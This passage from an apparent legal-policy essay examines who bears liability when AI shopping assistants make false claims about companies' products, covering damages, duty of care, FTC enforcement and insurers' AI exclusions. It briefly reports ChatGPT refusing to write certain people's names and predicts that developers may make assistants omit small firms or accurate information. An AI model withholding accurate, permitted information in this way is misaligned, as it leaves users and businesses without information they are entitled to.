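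The cost of litigation is another reason for restraint. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh shares Matt Perault's concern that lawsuits would burden start-ups most. He adds that juries may struggle to judge which designs are feasible. He also expects developers to respond by limiting what their models write about real people, including accurate information.

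A single mistake can also cause enormous losses. The misdated news story in *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* was about an old United Airlines bankruptcy, and the airline's share price fell from $12.30 to about $3 in 37 minutes in 2008 before trading resumed later that morning at $10.92. A developer could not predict the cost of compensating every investor who sold during those minutes, or easily insure against it. A cap on damages would solve this problem and still leave the developer liable for the accounting vendor's $3,000.

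Bishop's argument applies less well to the vendor, because he was concerned with people who use information and the vendor is the subject of it. The vendor benefits when the assistant recommends its software accurately, but not when the assistant falsely claims that the software corrupts records. Complete immunity is also a crude subsidy, because it rewards false answers as much as correct ones. It becomes harder to justify as developers find ways to charge vendors through advertisements and commissions.

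Palmer proposes that a provider should ordinarily owe a duty of care to people it charged or could have charged, directly or indirectly, if it could foresee how its work would affect them. Schäfer similarly asks whether the protected group or the customer pays for the protection and wants it at that price. Both rules concern expert services, but they suggest that a developer should owe more care to a vendor that pays it commission than to a company it has never dealt with. A vendor might gladly pay a slightly higher commission for a promise to correct errors. OpenAI's merchant terms do nearly the reverse, since they cap OpenAI's liability but not the merchant's.

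That assistants will drop small companies is still only a prediction. The nearest example is ChatGPT's refusal to write Brian Hood's name and a few others, which shows that a developer will sometimes accept a crude omission. But those names belonged to people, not to companies that compete for recommendations. A better test would be to ask assistants the same shopping questions before and after an important ruling and count how often they name small firms. Because models change for many other reasons, the test would also need results from a country where the ruling didn't apply.

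### Users, regulators and insurers

Competition could make developers more careful without a change in the law. If a rival assistant described products more accurately and the developer's losses from departing users rose from $300 to $600 a month, the $500 correction would pay for itself. Competition has this effect on statement A, because users discover the error, but not on statement C, unless independent tests check how the assistant describes products it advises against.

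A regulator could run those tests itself without waiting for a vendor to notice anything. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when an independent test had found it 53% accurate on general content. A developer that exaggerated the accuracy of its shopping assistant could face a similar case. But such a case would punish only the exaggeration, so a developer that promised nothing about accuracy would have less to fear.

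The FTC's current inquiry seems unlikely to help vendors much. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, first reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, added that the agency confirmed it was gathering information on possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Its investigation could lead to better testing in general, but false claims about accounting software are not an obvious priority.

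The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. If it could, even a 1% chance of a $30,000 penalty would add $300 to the developer's expected loss from statement A, enough to make the correction worthwhile.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the effect of liability, depending on how insurers set premiums. Suppose one vendor in four recovers damages, so the developer expects to pay $750 a month over statement A. If the developer buys insurance at a flat premium, the insurer pays those damages, and the developer again gains only $300 from correcting the statement. If the insurer tests the model and lowers the premium by more than $200 for removing the error, the developer corrects it.

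Many insurers have so far chosen to exclude AI instead. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability policies, the basic cover businesses buy against claims by outsiders. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed to use it or an equivalent, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By mid-year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in 49 states. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes similar exclusions spreading through professional liability policies.

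The broadest ISO exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury". That last category normally includes defamation and disparagement of another company's products, which are the accounting vendor's most promising claims. A narrower version excludes only that category. An insurer that uses either exclusion has no reason to measure accuracy, because the exclusion applies whether a model makes one mistake or a hundred in a thousand answers.

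The exclusions probably matter less to the large developers than to businesses that use their models. Standard general liability policies already exclude most of this cover for internet search and service companies. A furniture shop with its own AI assistant is more likely to have relied on its policy. If the assistant falsely disparages a manufacturer's chairs, the shop may now have no insurer to pay the manufacturer's claim. This gives the shop more reason to supervise its assistant, provided it knows about the exclusion.

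*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided insurance market with no clear standard, in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over claims. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), thinks insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company, DLTASKOP, wants to supply insurers with the evidence they need to price the risk, so she has an interest in persuading them that they lack it.

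Some specialist insurance does depend on measured performance. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched policies with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. These policies would help the accounting vendor only if the assessment tested how the tool describes other companies' products.

Insurance is least likely to weaken a notice rule. Standard general liability policies exclude statements that the policyholder published knowing they were false. A developer that ignores convincing evidence from a vendor comes close to doing that, so it would probably have to pay the damages itself.
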